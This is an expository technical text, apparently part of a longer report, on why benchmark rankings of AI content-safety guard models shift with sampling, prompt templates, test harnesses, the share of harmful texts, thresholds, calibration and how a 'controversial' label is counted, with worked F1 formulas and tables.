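Two benchmarks can rank the same guards differently even if both measure the same thing. Each contains only a sample of possible texts, and whoever runs the comparison has to choose prompts, software and a way of reading the answers. Researchers can measure these effects by testing the same models on different texts or with a different set-up.

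### Five general models and four guards on the same texts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested every model on the same 198 to 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. About half the texts were harmful. The benchmarks were BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard's dataset, an earlier version of Aegis, Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions), ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and ToxiChat (Reddit conversations, a different dataset from ToxicChat).

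Every label was converted to "flag" or "do not flag", but each benchmark kept its own definition of harmful content. As a check, two AI models relabelled 150 of the texts. Their agreement with the converted labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis.

The main ranking covers five general-purpose language models, which had to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). Four dedicated guards judged the same texts in their own formats, except those in Ethics, which fall outside what the guards are built to detect. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. Error direction is the false-positive rate minus the miss rate, so it is positive for a model that mainly over-blocks.

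| Model | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.075 | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.151 | 0.261 | −0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 0.403 | 0.102 | +0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 0.098 | 0.541 | −0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 0.848 | 0.077 | +0.77 |
| WildGuard (guard) | – | 0.131 | 0.109 | +0.02 |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | – | 0.187 | 0.167 | +0.02 |
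| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | – | 0.048 | 0.345 | −0.30 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | – | 0.038 | 0.502 | −0.46 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful ones. Among the guards, ShieldGemma 9B has the fewest false positives and the most misses. Ranking the four guards by false positives gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by misses (ρ = −0.8), so two leaderboards built from the same experiment could have different winners.

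Hu also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the five ranked models and the larger Qwen2.5-32B, confidence averaged 94% and accuracy 74%. OLMo-2-7B is the best calibrated of the five but fourth on F1, and the two rankings correlate at 0.4. Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict.

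### Fewer texts, nearly the same order

To test for sampling noise, Hu drew 50 texts at random from each benchmark, ranked the five general models again by average F1, and repeated this 200 times. The mean rank correlation (ρ) with the full ranking was 0.992, and 92% of the draws gave the same order. These figures are consistent with a single swap of neighbouring models in each of the other draws, which would give a ρ of 0.9 (0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.992). With 100 texts per benchmark, the order never changed. Changing the random seed made almost no difference to the error rates.

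A second check left out each of the seven benchmarks in turn. The F1 ranking stayed the same every time. The calibration ranking was less stable, and its correlation with the ranking from all seven fell to 0.7 when Aegis was left out.

Sampling noise was clearly small here, but these five models are easy to rank because their F1 scores are well separated. The gaps between neighbours in the ranking run from 0.031 to 0.196, whereas the overall scores of the seven guards that HiveTrace reports in full all lie within 0.044 of each other. The first check is also lenient, because the smaller samples come from the same texts as the full ranking. A ranking from new texts would probably match the full ranking a little less closely.

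Averaging results across benchmarks also reduces noise. Suppose a guard misses 20 of the 100 harmful texts in one benchmark. The standard error of its miss rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. If the guard has the same miss rate on seven such benchmarks, the standard error of the average is only 0.015.

Resampling texts also doesn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. Oblakov and colleagues trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro twice more from different random seeds, and its F1 on disguised Russian requests had a standard deviation of 0.011 across the three versions. This variation matters when claiming that one training method is better than another, but not when choosing between finished guards.

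### A stable average over benchmarks that disagree

Dropping one benchmark leaves six-sevenths of the data unchanged, so it can't show whether any two benchmarks agree. The next table gives the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate on two of the benchmarks, calculated from Hu's results, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | XSTest | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% (3) | 24.5% (1) |
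| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% (1) | 31.0% (3) |
| Mistral-7B | 18.0% (4) | 30.0% (2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5% (2) | 50.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% (5) | 39.5% (4) |

The XSTest and BeaverTails rankings have a correlation of −0.1. OLMo-2-7B beats Gemma-2-9B by 4.5 points on XSTest and loses to it by 26 on BeaverTails. The small lead on XSTest could be luck, but the gap between the two models changes by about 30 points across the benchmarks, which is more than four standard errors. Both tests used the same prompt and code, so those don't explain the change. The average ranking can therefore be stable even when the benchmarks behind it disagree about individual models.

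### Rewording the prompt

Hu then changed the prompt for four of the general models on three benchmarks, first by rewording the instructions and then by swapping the letters of the two options. On XSTest, a different model did best with each version of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors with the original prompt (10.5%), OLMo-2-7B with the reworded one (9%) and Gemma-2-9B with the letters swapped (7%). The leaders were only a few points apart, so chance may partly explain why the winner changed. Llama-3.1-8B's results changed far more. Its false-positive rate on XSTest was 97% with the original prompt, 49% after rewording and 33% after the swap.

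Guards usually come with a fixed format for this job, whereas general models don't. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) mainly compares published prompts with newly written ones, but it also tests what happens when a guard gets the wrong format. Five guards each judged 1,445 prompts under seven templates, six from guard families and one minimal generic template.

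| Guard | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 | 3–5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 | 4–5 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 | 3–5 |

The top two guards never changed places, while the other three appeared in four different orders. Even between the two templates that disagreed most, seven of the ten pairs of guards kept their order, which gives a τ of 0.4.

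The 1.0-point range for Qwen3Guard-8B is hardly more than the variation between repeat runs. With its own template, its accuracy was 85.8% here and 85.3% in Young's main test. ShieldGemma 2B's range is much too wide to be explained by variation between runs, but its highest and lowest scores both came from templates other than its own, which gave 63.2%. Evaluators who follow the makers' instructions, as HiveTrace did, avoid most of this problem.

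Young suggests that the stable guards have a better general understanding of harm. Five guards are weak evidence for that, and the three unstable ones did poorly throughout. Since 935 of the 1,445 prompts are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have scored 65%. Llama Guard 3 1B and Nemotron never reached that figure, and ShieldGemma 2B exceeded it with only two templates.

### One guard in two harnesses

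The test harness can affect the result even when the prompt format is right. Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same 945 Russian replies in two harnesses, one built for comparing guards and one for internal development. Only 61 of the replies were harmful. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 51 | 50 |
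| Harmful replies missed | 10 | 11 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 23 | 38 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

The internal harness produced 15 more false positives and one more miss, a net change of 16 verdicts out of 945, yet F1 fell by 0.085. The set has so few harmful replies that 15 extra false positives are a large number relative to the 50 correct flags. If half the replies had been harmful, the same error rates would have given F1 scores of 0.898 and 0.880.

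On disguised requests, of which 43% were harmful, the two harnesses gave almost identical F1 scores, 0.853 and 0.852, but their verdicts differed. The internal harness had 25 more false positives and 15 fewer misses, which nearly cancelled out in the F1 score.

Both harnesses used the same guard weights but different software to load the model and return its answers. Oblakov and colleagues don't identify which step changed the verdicts, but they rightly warn against mixing the two sets of results. In their comparison of 15 guards on these replies, HiveTraceGuard-Pro comes fourth with 0.756. Replacing that score with the 0.671 from the internal harness would put it ninth or lower.

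### Answers that contain no verdict

Some guards occasionally return something that the harness can't read as "safe" or "unsafe". This doesn't explain the gap between HiveTrace's two harnesses, since HiveTraceGuard-Pro gave a usable verdict on all but 3 of 77,643 texts in the comparison. Other guards failed more often, in the most extreme case on 421 of the 1,709 texts in a dataset, nearly a quarter.

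HiveTrace's published scores leave out texts on which a guard returns no verdict. Suppose a guard returns a verdict on 75 of 100 harmful texts and flags 60 of those 75. Its recall is 0.80 if the other 25 are left out and 0.60 if they count as errors. If a live service lets those 25 through, recall is 0.60. If it blocks them, recall rises to 0.85, but it also blocks every harmless text on which the guard returns no verdict.

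How unusable verdicts are counted can change a ranking. On Aegis 2.0 replies, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 has an F1 of 0.86, ahead of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B with 0.84. The NVIDIA guard gave no usable verdict on 36 of the 852 replies, and counting those as errors would lower its F1 to about 0.82, behind Qwen3Guard. The same guard gave unreadable answers to 13–21% of the prompts in Young's template test. Young defines accuracy as the share of prompts with the correct verdict, so an unreadable answer can't count as correct.

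### Two studies of chat models

Two further studies concern chat models instead of guards, but they examine set-up in more detail. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. For one of these, XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, they used 48 configurations. These differed in the prompt template, the number of worked examples in the prompt, how randomly the model chose its words, and how the harness read the answer. The harness either searched the generated text for a label or compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers.

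To test for a strict reversal, they compare two models, A and B, and count the configurations in which A scores higher and those in which B does. If either count is zero, no choice of configuration can reverse the order, although some may produce a tie. Otherwise, the order depends on the configuration. The reversal rate is the smaller count divided by the total number of configurations, so it can't exceed 0.5.

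On XSTest, the highest rate for any pair was 0.292, or 14 of 48 configurations. All six possible orders of the three models occurred, one of them only with the most random setting for choosing words. All six also occurred in the 39 configurations where the harness could read at least 95% of each model's answers, so unreadable answers weren't the cause.

This test is very strict because one configuration with a different result is enough to fail it, and a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 20 points. The three models also had similar average scores (0.85, 0.80 and 0.76), and each score came from only 295 prompts. Some of the reversals are therefore probably sampling noise. Set-up mattered much less for larger models on XSTest. Across four basic configurations, scores varied by 0.346 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.068 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

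A harness may also contain a bug. Before their final run, Li and colleagues found that their code cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the question. Fixing this and seven smaller faults changed one score by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same error could affect guards such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, whose prompt has the text to be judged near the end. An application that shortens prompts from the end could delete that text.

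The second study, Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), varied the instructions to an AI judge, a model that reads chatbots' replies and decides which are harmful, much as an output guard does. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them all to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assessed six chat models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the wording of the prompt.

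The ranking of the six chat models changed much less than these rates. The mean τ between prompts was 0.89, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and MiniMax M2 always had the lowest rate or tied for it. Most reversals were in the middle of the ranking, especially between GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of that pair differed between at least two of the 12 prompts in 84% of the samples. A sample counts towards that figure even if only one prompt differs from the rest, so the 84% makes the disagreement sound worse than it is.

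Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the share of replies judged harmful varied by up to 39.6 points. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Whether a reply that paraphrases a protected text counts as harmful depends on how the rules are read, so small changes in wording can change the verdict.

### A reversal that survives both explanations

Noise and test set-up can easily change the ranking of guards with similar scores, but they are a poor explanation for the clearest reversal between the OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat benchmarks. In HiveTrace's run, Llama Guard 3 8B led Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B by 13 points of F1 on OpenAI Moderation and trailed it by 25 on ToxicChat. By a rough estimate, the standard error of each score is about two points, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

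The reversal also appears in the separate run by Lek and colleagues, where Llama Guard 3 8B led by 13 points on OpenAI Moderation and trailed by 10 on ToxicChat. The two teams' ToxicChat scores differ, which changes the size of the gap on that benchmark, but Llama Guard 3 8B trailed in both runs.

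## A three-dataset average, and how the share of harmful texts changes the winner

The share of harmful texts also differs, at 31% in OpenAI Moderation and 7% in ToxicChat. F1 depends on that share, so the guard that ranks first by F1 can change with the proportion of harmful texts in a leaderboard's datasets.

Artificial Analysis published a leaderboard of this kind in 2026. It ran 15 models on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The models included WildGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, two versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's hosted moderation service and two general-purpose models given a short classifier prompt. Four of the 15 came from NVIDIA, the partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

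The headline score is the plain average of a model's F1 on the three datasets. Equal weighting keeps ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from determining the result alone. It also gives XSTest a third of the weight, although XSTest supplies only 6% of the prompts. WildGuardTest, which comes from the same collection as WildGuard's training data, also gets a third.

Even with equal weights, a dataset on which guards' scores differ widely affects the average more. Lek and colleagues ran five of the same guards on two of the three datasets. Ranks among the five are in brackets.

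| Guard | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 70.6 (1) | 94.6 (1) | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 68.9 (2) | 90.8 (2) | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 (3) | 82.0 (5) | 75.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 (4) | 88.4 (3) | 71.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 (5) | 83.4 (4) | 67.3 |

ShieldGemma 9B ranks last on XSTest but third on average, because it beats Llama Guard 3 by 14 points on ToxicChat and trails it by only 6 on XSTest. It could rank differently in Artificial Analysis's evaluation, since ShieldGemma takes a written guideline as input and Artificial Analysis wrote its own guideline.

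Leaving ToxicChat out can make a guard look much stronger. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the model card for one of the 15 guards, reports an F1 of 0.85 for prompts on both XSTest and WildGuard's test set but no score for ToxicChat. Oblakov and colleagues measured 0.49 for the same guard on ToxicChat. Including that score would lower the average from 0.85 to 0.73, although every guard in their run scored low on ToxicChat.

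### How F1 depends on prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, t a guard's recall and f its false-positive rate. The harmful texts that the guard flags make up a share t × p of the whole set, and the harmless texts that it flags make up f × (1 − p). Precision is therefore tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/t) = 2tp / (tp + p + f(1 − p))

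The denominator is the share of texts the guard flags plus the share that are harmful. When harmful texts are rare, p is small and 1 − p is close to 1, so even a low false-positive rate makes up much of the denominator.

In an invented example, guard A catches nearly all harmful texts but raises many false alarms, while guard B flags fewer texts. Each guard classifies two sets of 10,000 texts, with 5,000 of them harmful in the first set and 700 in the second.

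| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50% harmful: harmful texts flagged | 4,750 | 3,750 |
| 50% harmful: harmless texts flagged | 500 | 100 |
| **50% harmful: F1** | **0.93** | **0.85** |
| 7% harmful: harmful texts flagged | 665 | 525 |
| 7% harmful: harmless texts flagged | 930 | 186 |
| **7% harmful: F1** | **0.58** | **0.74** |

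A wins by 8 points on the first set and loses by 16 on the second, although neither guard has changed. Setting the two F1 formulas equal gives the prevalence at which the guards tie:

p / (1 − p) = (t_B f_A − t_A f_B) / (t_A − t_B) = (0.075 − 0.019) / 0.20 = 0.28

This gives p = 0.22. The share of harmful texts in seven common test sets ranges from 7% in ToxicChat to 100% in HarmBench, and only ToxicChat is below 22%. A would win on the other six if its error rates stayed the same.

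The share of harmful texts in each test also affects an average of F1 scores. Suppose three tests contain 7%, 44% and 44% harmful texts. Model A scores 0.58, 0.91 and 0.91 on them, and model B scores 0.74, 0.84 and 0.84. Model A scores higher on two of the three tests, but model B has the higher average, 0.81 to 0.80.

The formula also means that a given increase in the false-positive rate lowers the XSTest score far less than the ToxicChat score in an average of F1 scores. This is awkward because evaluators include XSTest mainly to detect over-blocking. If a guard with a recall of 0.90 sees its false-positive rate rise from 2% to 5%, its F1 falls by 13 points at ToxicChat's prevalence but by only 2 at XSTest's 44%.

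### Prevalence doesn't explain the real reversal

Guards A and B each have error rates that stay the same across datasets. If real guards behaved like this, moving from OpenAI Moderation to ToxicChat would help whichever guard raises fewer false alarms. That should be Llama Guard 3 8B rather than Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. Lek and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B flagged 32%. Yet Llama Guard 3 leads on OpenAI Moderation and falls behind on ToxicChat, the opposite of what we would expect from the datasets' shares of harmful texts.

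HiveTrace's scoring rule doesn't depend on the share of harmful texts. By this measure, OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 beats Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on OpenAI Moderation, 0.885 to 0.747, but loses on ToxicChat, 0.613 to 0.699. Since the winner changes even under this rule, the guards' error rates must differ between the two datasets.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's main problem on ToxicChat is that it misses 58% of the prompts the labellers considered toxic. With a recall of 0.42, its F1 couldn't exceed 0.59 even if it never raised a false alarm. Because few ToxicChat prompts are toxic, false alarms have a larger effect on F1 than they would on a balanced dataset, but the guard's published score implies a false-positive rate of only about 2%.

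### Ordering texts and choosing a threshold

A guard can also lose on F1 because its threshold is badly set. Suppose a guard gives three harmful texts scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three harmless ones scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. It ranks every harmful text above every harmless one, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and has a recall of zero. With a threshold of 0.3, it would classify all six correctly.

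The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and F1 at a fixed threshold measures how good its verdicts are. Lek and colleagues report both for 13 guards, with a threshold of 0.5 for every F1 score. They chose a single threshold because operators often don't know the share of harmful texts in advance, so they can't tune the threshold to it.

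ShieldGemma 2B comes close to the invented example. On SafeRLHF, where half the replies are harmful, it separates harmful from harmless replies fairly well, with an area of 90.9 out of 100, but its F1 is only 26.2. That F1 implies that it flags only roughly one harmful reply in six.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has the best average area of the 13 guards, at 94.1, but ranks fourth on average F1, at 82.8. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1, at 84.9, and an average area of 92.7. The difference is largest on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The table gives ranks among all 13 guards in brackets.

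| Guard | ToxicChat, area | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, area | OpenAI Moderation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.5 (4) | 77.6 (1) | 85.7 (6) | 75.1 (4) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 89.8 (2) | 68.9 (6) | 86.2 (4) | 68.5 (8) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 87.8 (3) | 64.4 (8) | 85.7 (5) | 66.1 (10) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.9 (11) | 54.0 (9) | 87.3 (2) | 79.1 (1) |

The last two rows help explain the reversal. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B rank the texts almost equally well, so most of the 13-point gap in F1 probably comes from their different thresholds. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3's area under the curve is 30 points lower than Qwen3Guard's. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because Llama Guard 3 gives many toxic prompts lower scores than harmless ones.

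Better thresholds would therefore narrow the gap on OpenAI Moderation and probably widen the one on ToxicChat, but they wouldn't make the two benchmarks agree. Across all 13 guards, the rank correlation between ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.54 by F1 and 0.53 by area. Both are well above the −1 for the five guards in HiveTrace's comparison, partly because the 13 include a few guards that do badly on both datasets.

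Verdicts also depend on how evaluators extract a score from the guard. LLaDA-Guard normally hides parts of the text and estimates how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The assumption that makes the text more predictable decides the verdict. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict "safe" or "unsafe" directly, the area under the curve on BeaverTails dropped only from 92.9 to 91.0, but F1 dropped from 82.2 to 73.4.

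Some guards have little to gain from a new threshold. Oblakov and colleagues tried other thresholds for HiveTraceGuard-Pro on their three development sets. The best common threshold, 0.532, raised the average macro-F1 by less than 0.001. Choosing the best threshold for each set separately added at most 0.003. The guard does worse on English texts than on Russian ones mainly because it is worse at ranking harmful English texts above harmless ones. The one exception was a set of Russian replies, on which a different threshold added 0.061.

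The researchers picked those per-set thresholds after seeing the labels. Some leaderboards also report F1 at the best possible threshold, which overstates the performance of a guard that operators will run at 0.5. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* therefore keeps best-threshold F1 and F1 at 0.5 in separate columns. Its software compares two scores only if the dataset release, label conversion, metric, threshold rule and harness all match.

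### What a guard's confidence is worth

A threshold of 0.5 has a clear meaning only if the guard is well calibrated, so that about half of the texts scored 0.5 are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A guard that is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and gets 80 right has an error of 15 percentage points.

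In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on public benchmarks in 2024. WildGuard did best on prompts, with an average calibration error of 14.4 points, and MD-Judge did best on replies, with 11.4. The researchers regard any error above 10 points as poor. Several guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

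Each guard's calibration error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 5.0 points on XSTest, 19.8 on ToxicChat and 33.8 on OpenAI Moderation. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it had a high F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9, so a guard's confidence can be unreliable even when its verdicts are good.

Lek and colleagues report lower figures that follow the same pattern. WildGuard's error is 3.3 points on XSTest, 8.0 on ToxicChat and 20.6 on OpenAI Moderation. Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated. Averaged over seven datasets, the error is 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3 8B, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 12B and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest, at 8.8.

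Some variation between datasets is unavoidable when the share of harmful texts changes. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a set with 50% harmful texts, then used on a service where 7% are harmful. If the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kind, the odds that a flagged text is harmful are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. A text with a score of 0.5 now has a 7% chance of being harmful, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.93 to flag only texts that are more likely harmful than not. LLaDA-Guard's training data was half safe and half unsafe, and its standard threshold assumes the same balance.

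Liu and colleagues tried to correct the guards' confidence without retraining them. Temperature scaling, the single-number rescaling that Hu also used, helped most with replies. It changes a guard's confidence without reordering the texts or moving any score across 0.5, so area and F1 stay the same. Contextual calibration worked better for prompts. It estimates how strongly a guard favours one verdict when the input contains nothing to judge, and corrects for that bias. It needs no labelled examples, but it can change verdicts and therefore rankings.

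A guard can have low calibration error and still classify prompts poorly. On ToxicChat, ShieldGemma 27B has the third-lowest calibration error of the 13 guards, 4.2 points, but an F1 of 30. Since 93% of ToxicChat is harmless, a guard that called every prompt safe with 93% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated without detecting any harmful prompts.

### When false alarms cost nothing

At the other extreme, some test sets consist entirely of attacks. With p = 1, the formula becomes F1 = 2t / (1 + t), which doesn't include the false-positive rate. A guard that flags everything scores 1, and one that flags half the texts at random scores 0.67.

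F1 also makes mediocre recall look better on test sets where every item is harmful. NVIDIA reports an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71 for its Nemotron 3.5 guard on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with images. Every item there is unsafe, so accuracy is the same as recall, and both scores mean that the guard missed 45% of the attacks.

HiveTrace's final check of its own guard shows why a test made up only of attacks cannot measure over-blocking. Oblakov and colleagues held back 156 Russian dialogues until the guard was finished. All 156 user messages were attacks, and the guard caught 91% of them, for an F1 of 0.953. The dialogues also contained 71 safe replies from the chatbot, and the guard flagged 40 of these, or 56%. Many continued a role-play that the attacker had started without adding anything harmful. The sample is small.

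Including a few harmless texts in a test doesn't stop guards that flag almost everything from scoring highest. Four of the 35 guards in HiveTrace's comparison have false-positive rates of at least 0.95 on the English part of XSafety, a multilingual safety test, yet three of those four outscore every other guard on it.

| Guards on XSafety (English) | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 96.0 | 1.000 |
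| Second | 73.0 | 0.975 |
| Third | 71.7 | 1.000 |
| Best of the 31 with rates below 0.95 | 67.5 | – |

When a guard flags every harmless text (f = 1), its F1 equals 2tp / (1 + tp), where tp is the share of all texts that are both harmful and flagged. A score of 96.0 requires a tp of 0.92, so at least 92% of the texts are harmful by the test's labels. The third-place guard flags every harmless text and must miss at least 39% of the harmful ones, yet it beats all 31 guards with lower false-positive rates. Each of the top three scores 0.05 or less under HiveTrace's own scoring rule.

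The choice of harmless texts in a test also matters. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards and general models on text, images, audio and video. MultiGuard looks excellent on jailbreaks, where it had the highest score, 95.2 out of 100, and on ordinary harmless questions, where it scored 96.3.

The researchers then replaced every word of some text prompts with the placeholder "[MASK]", leaving no content to judge, and MultiGuard still flagged 90% of them. It also flagged 84% of harmless pictures paired with instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks. Its high jailbreak score may therefore come partly from reacting to unusual formats rather than to harmful content. A false-positive rate measured on everyday questions would not have shown this.

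### Measures that don't change with prevalence

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on prevalence when each is calculated separately. Any score built from these two alone has the same property, including HiveTrace's harmonic mean and balanced accuracy, the plain average of recall and specificity. Macro-F1 doesn't have it, despite giving harmful and harmless texts equal weight. For the invented guards:

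| Measure | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1, 50% harmful | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Macro-F1, 7% harmful | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Errors in 10,000 texts, 7% harmful | 965 | 361 |

A beats B in the first two rows, whatever share of the texts is harmful. These measures make comparisons between datasets fairer, but they don't show how the guard would perform where harmful texts are rare. When 7% of texts are harmful, A makes nearly three times as many errors as B, and 58% of its flags are false alarms. When 1% are harmful, 91% of its flags are false alarms. Plain accuracy would reflect the extra errors, but it has a worse flaw, since a guard that never flags anything is 93% accurate on ToxicChat.

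The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, doesn't depend on the share of harmful texts or on the guard's threshold. It is the probability that a guard scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's AUROC is 0.985 on a Russian set of paired topics and 0.888 on the English texts of Aegis 2.0. AUROC doesn't show whether the guard's actual threshold is well chosen. It also averages over all false-positive rates, including rates of 30% or 50% that few services would tolerate.

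The area under the precision-recall curve requires no chosen threshold, but it still depends on the share of harmful texts. A guard that scores texts at random gets an area of about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.50 on SafeRLHF, because those are the datasets' shares of harmful texts. The measure is useful for comparing guards on one dataset, as with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, but an average over datasets with different shares is harder to interpret.

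Another option is to tune every guard to the same false-positive rate, say 1%, and compare recall. This suits services that can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. It requires the guards' scores and enough harmless texts to set the threshold reliably. One per cent of the harmless prompts is about 47 in ToxicChat but only two or three in XSTest, where a couple of odd prompts could determine the threshold.

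The most transparent way to report results is to publish recall and the false-positive rate for each dataset. Artificial Analysis does this in effect by reporting recall and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, alongside the average F1. With those two numbers and an estimate of the share of harmful texts in their own traffic, readers can use the formula to calculate the F1 a guard would get on that traffic.

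The result is reliable only to the extent that the test texts resemble the traffic, because a guard's false-positive rate varies with the kind of text it checks. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags about 2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which real users typed into a chatbot, but 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which researchers wrote to sound dangerous.

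## A guard that is first or tenth depending on one label

Recall and the false-positive rate assume that a guard answers either "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, can also answer "controversial", so anyone scoring it has to decide how to count that answer. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Reetu Raj Harsh, Bhaskarjit Sarmah and Stefano Pasquali of Domyn, compares 14 guards. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranks either first or tenth among them, depending on how "controversial" is counted.

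Their benchmark pools 79,331 texts from four collections. They rank guards by recall, because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm, and they count "controversial" as unsafe. The table shows Qwen3Guard's results under both rules, with its rank among the 14 guards in brackets. The ranks, false-positive rates and some accuracy figures are calculated from the published scores.

| | "Controversial" counted as unsafe | "Controversial" counted as safe |
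|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.0% (1) | 46.8% (10) |
| Precision | 68.8% (11) | 89.1% (1) |
| F1 | 0.756 (2) | 0.613 (8) |
| Accuracy | 70.4% (5) | 67.8% (7) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 (7) | 0.70 (5) |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 7% |

Counting "controversial" as unsafe raises the guard's recall by 37 points and lowers its precision by 20 points. Its balanced accuracy is slightly higher when "controversial" counts as safe.

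The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard called about 30,200 texts controversial, or 38% of the benchmark. According to the benchmark's labels, 53% of these were harmful, compared with 89% of the texts it called unsafe and 26% of those it called safe, so "controversial" does mark doubtful cases. Treating all the controversial texts as unsafe catches about 16,150 more harmful texts and blocks about 14,050 more harmless ones.

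Harsh and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that a live service must either block a text or let it through. But that doesn't settle which a service should do when a text is about as likely to be harmless as harmful.

Ambiguous verdicts also affect rankings in tests of chat models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used AI judges to assess replies from 16 small language models and varied how it counted ambiguous verdicts. The gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places with a GPT judge and 4.5 with a Llama judge.

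### Why Qwen3Guard has a third label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the third label is needed because test sets and services differ on what counts as unsafe, so no single boundary suits them all. It defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. An operator treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

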